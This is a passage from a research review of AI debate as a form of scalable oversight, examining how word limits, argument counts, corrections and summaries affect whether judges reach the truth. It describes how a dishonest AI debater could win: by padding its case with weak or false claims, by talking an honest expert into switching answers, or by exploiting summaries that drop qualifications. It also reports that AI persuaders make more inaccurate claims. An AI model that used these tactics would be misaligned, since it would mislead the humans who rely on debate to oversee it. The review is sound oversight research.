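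Asking jurors about each element separately may not help either. Irvine describes a six-hour mock trial, published by Wiggins and Breckler in 1990, that compared verdict forms with and without separate questions on the elements. The form had no observed effect on who won, but jurors who answered the separate questions awarded higher damages.

### Letting the AI systems settle the disagreement first

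Another option is to give the judge less to work out. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions on which they had given different answers, one of them correct. Every turn, each model identified the main point of disagreement, reconsidered its confidence, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when the models agreed, or after five turns. A weaker model then read the discussion and chose an answer. For comparison, the same models either debated for five turns without being able to change sides, or wrote five turns of argument without seeing each other's.

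| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

On average, judges did worse with a debate than with two independent arguments of the same number of turns. On the hardest set of questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, independent arguments also beat disagreement resolution by about 19 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effort of following an exchange over several turns may sometimes outweigh its benefits.

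The weakest judges gained most from disagreement resolution. In a comparison using only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can follow a complex debate and learn from the conflict. All three judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4) are far weaker than current models, so newer judges might also do better with debate, unless debaters' arguments have become harder to follow too.

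The judge did very little in the new method, though. The two experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. Jiang and colleagues report how often the judge accepted the shared answer only for GPT-4o-mini, which did so in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depended almost entirely on which expert switched to the other's answer. When GPT-4o switched, it went from the correct answer to the wrong one more than a third of the time. A judge that knew which expert in each pair was more accurate, and always took that expert's first answer, would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with disagreement resolution.

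Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are sincerely looking for the right answer. A dishonest debater would refuse to give way. If it persuaded the honest one to change its answer, the judge would see both experts agree and have no objection to check.

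## Length and number of arguments in human debate and persuasion

Debating tournaments and courts limited the length of arguments long before anyone proposed AI debate, and psychologists have tested whether people find a case more convincing when it contains more arguments. These settings show how people use a limit when they want to win and how audiences respond to the number of arguments. They rarely show which limits help the correct side win, because few of them involve questions with a known right answer.

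### Competitive debate and unanswered points

Policy debate, a contest between two-person teams in American schools and universities, sets a time limit for every speech. At high school tournaments, each of the four debaters usually makes one eight-minute speech and one five-minute rebuttal. Judges generally treat an argument that the other team doesn't answer as conceded. Debaters have adapted by speaking fast, often at more than 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of conversation.

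When speaking time is limited, debaters benefit from speaking quickly and making many points, because a point can take longer to answer than to make. For example, each side might have one speech, and a point might take 10 seconds to make and 30 seconds to answer.

| Limit | Points made | Points answered | Points conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight minutes each | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| Four minutes each | 24 | 8 | 16 |
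| Eight minutes each, both speaking twice as fast | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| Eight minutes each, at most 16 points | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Shortening both speeches or speaking faster still leaves two-thirds of the points unanswered, because the share depends only on how much longer an answer takes than a point. Capping the number of points does change the share. Without a cap, the first speaker can guarantee that one point goes unanswered by making 17, which takes less than three minutes and leaves five minutes for the speaker's main argument.

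Both sides can use this tactic, but the dishonest side probably gains more from it. An honest debater may run out of true points, while a dishonest one can invent false ones. The advantage grows if false points take longer to answer than true ones, although a short correction is sometimes enough.

The order of the speeches can also make one team's task harder, whether or not the proposal is a good one. In the middle of a policy debate, the team arguing against the proposal speaks twice in a row, for eight minutes and then five. The other team then has a single five-minute rebuttal to answer all 13 minutes.

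Debaters and judges have ways to handle a large number of quick arguments. A debater can group several points that share an assumption and answer them together. Many judges also ignore an unanswered claim if the speaker gave no reason for it. In British Parliamentary debate, the format of the world universities championship, speeches last seven minutes and judges weigh the arguments as a well-informed voter might, so a list of quick, unsupported points does little to persuade them.

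The same arithmetic applies to word limits in AI debate. If a claim takes 15 words and an answer takes 45, a 150-word speech has room for ten claims but only three answers. But under the one-flaw rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, the answering debater would need to refute only one claim.

### The length of appeal briefs

Courts also limit how much each side can argue, but an appeal judge has time to read and can reject a point even if nobody answered it. *"Too Many Notes"?* (Sisk and Heise, 2015) studied appeals in the US federal courts, where each side's main brief (its written argument) could contain up to 14,000 words at the time. Judges often complain that briefs are too long, and one former chief judge wrote that when judges see a lot of words, they immediately think "LOSER, LOSER."

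Sisk and Heise checked this advice against a random sample of civil appeals decided from 2010 to 2013 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They included only cases with lawyers on both sides and recorded how each judge voted. Judges voted to overturn at least part of the lower court's decision 34% of the time.

| Average brief length in words | When the side won the judge's vote | When it lost |
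|---|---|---|
| Appellant (the party that appeals) | 10,355 | 8,776 |
| Appellee (the party that won in the lower court) | 9,752 | 10,491 |

Appellants who filed fewer than about 3,000 words lost every time, while those who filed between 10,001 and 11,000 won nearly 55% of the votes. Longer briefs were still linked to success for appellants after Sisk and Heise adjusted for case type, party type, the lawyers' experience and whether the court heard oral argument. For appellees, length made no clear difference in the main analysis. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and Sisk, 2020), a later study of three federal appeals courts, again found no evidence that short briefs persuade better.

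Sisk and Heise think the complexity of the case is a more likely explanation for these results than length itself. A complicated case gives the lower court more chances to make a mistake and takes longer to explain. The results don't show that adding words wins appeals, an idea Sisk and Heise call absurd. An appellant with a hopeless case may have little to say, and padding the brief would not win the appeal. The adjustments capture complexity only roughly, since two contract disputes at the same stage can differ greatly in difficulty. The study also can't show what would happen above the 14,000-word limit, or whether the side that won was right.

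The study's more useful suggestion is that appellants need more space than appellees. An appellant has to describe what happened in the lower court, show where it went wrong and overcome the appeal judges' tendency to leave decisions alone. An appellee can often just defend the decision as it stands. In 2014, a committee proposed lowering the limit to 12,500 words, and Sisk and Heise warned that this could hurt appellants more. If they are right, the lower limit would favor the side whose case takes fewer words to make, as in the contract with twelve conditions.

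### Three arguments or nine

In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo assigned students to read either three or nine arguments for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. The arguments were either all strong or all weak. The researchers also varied how much the students had at stake, telling some that the exam could come soon enough to affect them and others that it would come too late.

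Students with little at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take the exam paid more attention to quality. Adding strong arguments made the case more convincing to them, but adding weak ones didn't help.

*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) explains the first result by a rule of thumb, which is that people take a longer message to be a stronger one. They can see at a glance that there are nine arguments, but they have to read carefully to judge whether the arguments are good. The rule often works because people with a good case tend to have more to say. It fails when someone deliberately adds weak arguments, which AI systems that learn to win debates would have a reason to do.

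Careful readers can reasonably agree more after reading nine strong arguments than after three, because nine contain more evidence. A limit that keeps a debater from padding may therefore also keep out good evidence.

Later work mostly tested the finding about argument quality rather than the one about number. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports that many studies confirmed that people with a lot at stake respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* found the same pattern in two experiments but describes the earlier results as "somewhat unstable." Stiff's *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a meta-analysis of how supporting information affects attitudes, argues that the two-route theory behind the 1984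 experiment is too limited and that both involvement and prior knowledge change how people respond.

Adding weak arguments to strong ones may even make a message less persuasive. One later experiment, also about a final-year exam, found this effect among involved readers, although results from the few earlier tests had disagreed. A debater facing a careful judge may therefore do better to leave out weak points even if no limit requires it.

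The effect of a cap on the number of arguments should therefore depend on the judge. If the judge reads quickly and has no stake in the answer, like the online workers OpenAI first hired to judge debates, a cap removes a cue that the dishonest side can exploit. With a careful judge, this benefit mostly disappears, and the cap may exclude strong arguments.

### More claims and lower accuracy

Language models can produce supporting points far faster than people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

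The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, raising agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from research on human persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than this basic instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions they tested.

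But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasized facts and evidence, and 62% of those claims were accurate. When told to use the other strategies, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The table compares the average condition with estimates for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

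| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in agreement, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these figures, an average conversation contains about one inaccurate claim, and the most persuasive ones contain between six and seven. An opponent would have to find those among 22 claims and answer them.

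False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but did not become more persuasive. Across conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no clear effect after controlling for the total number of claims. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. If so, lying gave no special advantage for a cap on claims to remove. A cap would remove some falsehoods, but it would also weaken an honest persuader's case.

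### An AI held to human length

A second set of experiments tested a length limit directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the policy issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research, but the AI models still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

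The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a follow-up, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. They still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait as long as a human would, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

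This limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A long message that arrives instantly may leave the reader less time to think of objections.

Under a tight word limit, the AI's word count fell by a larger proportion than its number of claims. Multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one. The AI went from one claim every 52 words to one every 29, and presumably spent fewer words explaining each claim. A speech limit in AI debate could have the same effect, giving the judge fewer claims but making each one harder to assess.

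Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes. Across the groups they compared, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. In a model that included both claims and words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasiveness. Their data don't show why. Each claim might add to the effect, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular reader, or readers might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

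The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The reported gains from coaching imply that the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better.

The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, though they had no opposing debater to point them out. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

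### Whether the truth persuades better

These policy questions had no agreed right answer, so the experiments can't show whether the side with the truth has an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend, whether or not it was true. As in consultancy, there was no opponent.

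In the last of four experiments, the advisor was either another participant or the model GPT-5. On the final question, the advisor always argued against the participant's own answer.

| Advisor | Success when arguing for the true answer | Success when arguing for the false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

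The truth advantage was 32 points for human advisors and 15 points for the AI, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The AI's advantage also fell just short of statistical significance. If each advisor defends the truth half of the time, people end up with the right answer in about 66% of cases after talking to a person and 58% after talking to the AI. The AI defended both true and false answers more successfully than human advisors did, but its lead was larger for false answers.

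In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the truth had no advantage. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI advisor's truth advantage is about 1 point for people who are 50% confident in their initial answer and about 17 points for people who are 90% confident. Most of this advantage comes from people who were already confident in the right answer and so were harder to mislead.

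This is discouraging for AI debate, where judges usually start out unsure. But the honest debater might give an unsure judge the knowledge that let confident participants resist a false argument, though Jones and colleagues didn't test this.

Some of the truth advantage may come from persuaders defending false answers badly. The AI advisors gave in during 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. Excluding the conversations where they gave in slightly weakened the overall truth advantage, which then fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave in, and a system trained to win debates probably wouldn't either.

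People seem to have more trouble arguing for something they think is false. When human advisors had to argue against their own earlier answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were much closer, at 56% and 43%. An AI that can argue fluently for either side may not have this difficulty, which could help explain its smaller truth advantage.

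Human advisors also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the true answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. They often invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. In a debate, the dishonest side could exploit such mistakes, as it sometimes did in the study by Michael and colleagues.

In the third experiment, some participants talked with an AI advisor, while others saw only a message naming the answer it recommended. On the first four questions, when participants did not learn whether the advisor had been right, conversations persuaded them of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 48% of the time. The message alone persuaded them 25% of the time when its answer was true and 32% when it was false. The comparison is imperfect because each advisor was either right on all four questions or wrong on all four, but it suggests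 that a speech limit tight enough to rule out explanation would remove any advantage true answers have.

Length could also explain part of the difference between human and AI advisors, since GPT-5's messages had a median of 237 characters and the humans' had a median of 56. Jones and colleagues did not vary message length, so they can't separate its effect from the effect of skill.

None of these studies of briefs, argument counts or AI persuaders varied length while holding content fixed. In the appeals, the lawyers chose the length of their briefs. Petty and Cacioppo's longer messages contained more arguments, and the word limit on the AI removed two-thirds of its claims. A direct test would present the same claims and evidence in 50 words and in 300, for both the true and the false answer to a question.

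## What is lost when claims and corrections are shortened

Most ways of shortening an argument change what it claims or how much of it the judge can check, so it is hard to present the same case in 50 words as in 300. A speech limit forces debaters to shorten their own arguments and their corrections of the opponent's. A judge short of time may also read an AI-written summary instead of the debate.

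### Three ways to shorten an argument

Compression means restating an argument in fewer words. A debater can remove repetition, remove qualifications, or replace the steps with a bare conclusion or a reference to a document that contains them. Take the contract with twelve conditions again, and suppose that condition seven is about delivery dates. The debater arguing for compliance makes this accurate argument in exactly 100 words:

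> The supplier delivered the pumps on time. Condition seven set a deadline of 1 May, but both parties signed an amendment that moved the deadline for the pumps to 15 May. The amendment covers only the pumps, so the valves were still due on 1 May. The receipt shows that the pumps arrived on 12 May.

Each version below has 25 words.

| What the debater removes | Shortened argument | What the judge can no longer check |
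|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Condition seven set a 1 May deadline. A signed amendment moved it to 15 May for pumps only. The receipt shows pumps arriving 12 May. | Who signed the amendment |
| Qualifications | The supplier delivered on time. A signed amendment moved the deadline to 15 May, and the receipt shows that the goods arrived on 12 May. | Whether the new deadline applies to everything the supplier delivered |
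| Steps | The pumps arrived on time under condition seven as amended. The amendment and the receipt prove this for the pumps, though not for the valves. | Any of the dates, without opening both documents |

Removing repetition loses very little here, but only because the original makes its main point five times. Even so, the shortened version has "signed" in place of "both parties signed," so the judge can't tell whether the buyer agreed. A tightly written argument has almost no repetition to remove, so a debater who must shorten it has to cut qualifications or steps.

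Without its qualification, the argument covers all the goods. If the valves came on the same truck as the pumps, they were 11 days late, and the shortened argument hides a breach. If they came in April, the supplier complied, but the honest debater has made a false claim about the valves that the opponent can expose.

Replacing steps with a reference does less harm while the debate is continuing. In the halving method, debaters routinely state results without the steps behind them, and the opponent chooses which result they must expand. If the last speech leaves out steps, nobody can ask for them, so the judge has to look them up or take the conclusion on trust.

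### Whether false claims are shorter than their refutations

People often say that refuting a lie takes far more words than telling it. The best-known version of this complaint is about energy rather than length, and a speech limit restricts only length. In 2013, the programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it.

A true statement often needs exceptions that a false generalization leaves out. "The supplier delivered on time" is five words long. If the pumps were on time but the valves were late, an accurate statement has to distinguish the two and explain why their deadlines differed.

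A debater can refute a generalization without giving a full and accurate account of the subject. *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning*, a study of how people reason about if-then statements, uses the example that if a cat is happy, she purrs. Only a happy cat that isn't purring contradicts this, and one is enough, even though explaining when cats purr might take pages. The 12-word sentence "The valves were due on 1 May and arrived on 12 May" refutes the claim that a supplier always delivers on time.

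The judge also has to accept the counterexample. According to the same study, people treat a counterexample either as proof that the generalization is false or as impossible. A judge who already believes the generalization may therefore doubt the counterexample, and the honest debater will then need more words to document it.

How long a refutation has to be depends on the form of the claim:

| False claim | What refutes it |
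|---|---|
| The supplier met all twelve conditions | One failed condition |
| Most of the 99 papers support the drug | 50 papers that don't |
| The supplier failed at least one condition | All twelve conditions, each met |
| Suppliers like this one deliver on time | Unclear until the speaker says how many of them, and how often |

The first and third rows are the two sides of the contract dispute, so the asymmetry can favor either side.

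The claim in the last row is short and hard to refute. Peters and Chin-Yee point out in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) that a sentence like "children like sweets" may mean some, most or all children. A debater who makes such a claim can dismiss any counterexample as an exception. If the rules let the opponent ask "how many?" and hold the debater to the answer, the claim becomes one of the other kinds in the table.

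### Experiments on longer and shorter corrections

A logically complete refutation can still fail to convince anyone. Psychologists have tested corrections of different lengths, usually by showing people a false claim, correcting it and asking what they believe. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections reduced the effect of the false claim by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 remained. Reductions were larger when corrections were more detailed. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers, concludes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that a simple denial or brief explanation is "largely ineffective."

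That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because more detailed corrections also went with a larger remaining effect of the false claims. Within a single experiment, a correction that removes more of a false belief leaves less of it behind. Across studies, both figures can rise together if some false claims were more convincing to begin with, and researchers may have written longer corrections for those claims.

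*Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain, describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues in which longer corrections worked no better than short ones. One group read each false belief followed only by "This statement is false." A second group also read an explanation averaging 56 words, and a third saw an image as well. The researchers had expected the explanation to help, but all three corrections worked equally well, even a week and a month later.

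*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* lists several other experiments in which a refutation, which explains why a claim is wrong, worked better than a retraction, which only says that it is wrong. Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues found this in 2020 with refutations of at most 140 characters, although the advantage in belief appeared after a week and not after a day. Swire and colleagues found it with refutations of about 500 characters. Each of these experiments compared one length with a bare denial, so they don't show whether 500 characters work better than 140. A ten-page correction of myths about autism treatments also worked, but it included training in recognizing bias, which may explain the result better than its length does.

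The number of counterarguments seems to matter less than some advice suggested. Cook (2011), in *The Debunking Handbook Part 3*, warned of an "overkill backfire effect," in which too many counterarguments strengthen the belief they attack. Ecker and colleagues tested this in three 2019 experiments and found that four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did, while irrelevant counterarguments didn't reduce it. Schmid and Betsch, in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments and found that leaving a science denier unanswered harmed the audience's attitudes toward behavior such as vaccination. Correcting the facts and exposing the denier's rhetorical technique both helped, but they found no evidence that doing both worked better than doing one.

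Another way to save words is to leave the false claim out of the correction. Some researchers recommended this because repeating a claim makes it more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* notes that one often-cited study behind this advice remains unpublished. The paper's own four experiments suggest that the format of a correction makes little difference. In a debate, the judge has already read the false claim, and if a rebuttal doesn't mention it, the judge may find it hard to tell which statement is being rebutted.

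Newer work hasn't settled the question of length. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they give a detailed reason. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom saw social media posts with short corrections from other users. The corrections reduced belief in the misinformation slightly in Brazil and India, often by too little to be statistically significant, and even less in the United Kingdom. Adding a link to a fact-check made little difference. Participants couldn't open the link, so it was like a debater citing a document that the judge can't read.

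Readers also don't have to remember an explanation for it to change their beliefs. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, found that people forgot many details of fact-checking articles but still believed the rumor less a week later. The articles worked much better on American readers, who lacked prior knowledge and political views about the subject, than on French ones, and debate judges are often in the same position as the Americans. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found in two experiments with 6,983 people that the effects of fact-checks largely fade within two weeks, but this matters less in debate, where the judge decides right away.

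A bigger difference between these experiments and a debate is who makes the correction. "This statement is false" can work when it comes from a source that readers have no reason to doubt, such as an experimenter. In a debate, either side can say this about any claim the other makes, so the judge learns nothing from the denial alone. A useful rebuttal needs room for at least one reason that the judge can check. The evidence that more room helps beyond that is weak, and in most of these experiments nobody disputed the correction.

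### AI summaries that drop qualifications

Someone other than the debaters may do the shortening. Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten language models to summarize 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles, which gave them 4,900 summaries. Expert coders then looked for three ways in which a summary could broaden a conclusion:

- It could turn a finding about particular participants into a statement about a whole group.
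- It could change the past tense to the present, as if a result from one sample held generally.
- It could turn a description into a recommendation.

In one example, the original 43-word conclusion was that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, without affecting their body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B shortened this to 18 words, calling the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. Its version omits the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and adds the word "safe".

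The table shows how often newer models broadened or narrowed conclusions when they summarized 100 medical abstracts. For the middle column, the models were instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Broadened, simple request | Broadened, told to be accurate | Narrowed, simple request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% | 3% |
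| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% | 3% |

The errors mostly went in one direction, so averaging several summaries wouldn't remove them. Asking for accuracy made the errors more common in every model tested except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones. If so, the bias comes partly from human judges, whom debate is supposed to help.

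Shortening a text doesn't have to broaden its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at medical experts' summaries of the full articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts'. For summaries of abstracts, setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

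The percentages probably overstate the harm, since they include small changes such as "did not increase" becoming "does not increase." Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't check whether the broader conclusions were true. All the models are now out of date, but most of the newer ones in the study did worse than the older ones, so the problem may not have gone away.

### Judging from a summary of the debate

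Losing a qualification can do more damage in a summary of a debate than in other summaries, because a good debate narrows a large question down to a detail. Suppose two AI systems argue about whether dulaglutide controls young people's blood sugar for years. The honest side's best point is that the trial lasted only 26 weeks. If the summary leaves out that figure, the judge sees a successful trial and a vague objection to it.

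Suppose the honest side in such debates wins 80% of the time when the summary includes that side's key qualification and 20% when it doesn't. If the summarizer drops the qualification in 30% of debates, the honest win rate falls to 62%. Dropping qualifications favors whichever side defends the broader claim, so it would help the honest side when its opponent relies on an exception that sounds important but isn't.

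Summaries also make it harder for the judge to catch misrepresentation. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, readers trusted speakers less if they distorted what an opponent had said, and found their contributions less reasonable. A judge can penalize a distortion only after seeing what the opponent said. If the summary repeats the distortion, or corrects it without mentioning it, the judge won't know to penalize the dishonest debater.

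A judge who gets only a summary has little except testimony to work with, but even a judge who sees the original speeches may fail to check them. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps a weak judge only if the judge treats the critic's speech as a set of claims to verify and not as testimony to summarize. In two of their model pairings, debate had no effect, and the judges' verification rate fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined.

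Some experiments use summaries in a different kind of AI debate, where the agents cooperate. In *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), several agents work on math problems and read each other's earlier solutions, and none is trying to mislead the others. One version replaces the transcript with an AI-written summary that highlights where the agents agree and disagree. Each agent then solves the problem again, so it can recover from a bad summary. Before any exchange, groups of two to eight agents got 74.5% to 78.8% of grade-school problems right by majority vote. A judge who can't solve the problem alone can't recover from a bad summary this way.

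In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work, the judge can read only a tiny part of the debate but doesn't need a summary, because the opponent picks entries for the judge to read from the transcript itself. A summarizer may drop the 26 weeks as a detail, but an opponent who knows that the case depends on them has a strong incentive to show them to the judge. Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving different judges the same debates in full, as an AI-written summary, or as passages of the summary's length that the debaters select.

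## What AI debate experiments show about length

To find out which side a length limit favors, researchers have to run the same debates under at least two limits. Most AI debate experiments use one limit and vary something else, such as the judge or the debaters' skill, so they can show that debate works at a given length but not whether it would work better at another. The experiment with four or six pixels compared two limits, but its debaters used no words.

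Some studies have varied the number of words in debates. Khan and colleagues tried different speech lengths and numbers of rounds in side experiments. Elasky and colleagues showed judges the same debates with and without the speeches that followed the opening statements. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues lengthened only one side's speeches in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Carro and colleagues kept length fixed in their 2026 study of little-known scientific developments. Carro, Mester and colleagues also kept it fixed in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), where language models debated moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer.

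| Study | Length of the debates | What the researchers changed about length |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Up to 750 characters per turn, until the judge stops | Nothing |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Three turns of about 200 words per side | Nothing |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Three turns of up to 100 words per side | Nothing |
| Khan and colleagues | Three turns of up to 150 words per side | Words per turn and number of rounds |
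| Elasky and colleagues | An opening and two rounds of speeches | Whether the judge saw the later speeches |
| Liu and colleagues | Three turns per side | Length of one side's speeches |

### Why debates helped in 2023 but not in 2022

Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates with one turn per side, and then with two, on hard reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. Neither version helped human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used longer debates on questions from the same dataset, and their judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The table gives the judges' accuracy in Khan and colleagues' main experiment.

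| What the judge read | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The later experiments changed more than the number of turns, so they don't establish that a debate needs at least three. Their judges could not see the story, so a debate could help them just by passing on quotations. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and they cite the 2022 experiments as examples. The comparison also changed, from whether debate helped at all (Parrish and colleagues) to whether it beat consultancy (Michael and colleagues).

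The debaters also differed. People wrote the arguments in 2022 and in the main experiment of 2023. Michael and colleagues also tried AI debaters but found no benefit. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues also trained 30 human judges and kept 21, dropping those who often disagreed with the others or explained their decisions poorly.

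The number of turns is an unlikely explanation, because Khan and colleagues varied it from one to six and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. A single turn can therefore be enough when the judge depends on the debaters for evidence, at least if the judge is an AI.

Comparing accuracy across studies can also suggest an effect of length where there is none. The debates in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study and in Khan and colleagues' study were about equally long, roughly 600 words for both sides together. Carro and colleagues' human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading three turns of at most 100 words per side, while accuracy in Khan and colleagues' study reached 88%. Khan and colleagues set a higher limit of 150 words, but only as a cutoff. They asked their debaters for 100 words, and GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to that. The 30-point gap must therefore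 come mostly from other differences, such as the questions, the judges and the verified quotations.

The 2026 study shows that people can learn something from a 600-word debate when there is no hidden text. Consultancy had no such effect, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. AI judges reading debates of the same length gave mixed results. When they were not told to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. If the same 600 words help one judge and perhaps mislead another, no single length is likely to be best for all judges.

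### Longer speeches and AI judges

Khan and colleagues first suspected a problem with length when they let a debater revise its arguments after reading criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were better. To check, they held a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each competed in three versions, told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, which covered 291 questions.

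The debaters' Elo ratings in the tournament rose with the number of words. Elo is a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a measure of skill. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates, and one rated 200 points above should win about 76%.

These ratings measure each debater's persuasiveness, combining debates where it argued for the correct answer with debates where it argued for the wrong one. The tournament therefore shows that longer arguments beat shorter ones, but not whether the honest side would win more often if both sides wrote 300 words instead of 100. If both sides write the same amount, a judge's preference for length favors neither side, although the judge may still find longer debates harder or easier to assess.

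To limit the effect of length, Khan and colleagues rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. With only a maximum, one side could have written 150 words against the other's 40. One side could still write twice as much as the other, but length no longer seemed to decide the winner. Debaters that revised their arguments tended to write more than debaters that picked the best of several drafts, but they were less persuasive.

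Verbosity bias also differs between AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers to judge. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

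| Judge | Verbosity score |
|---|---|
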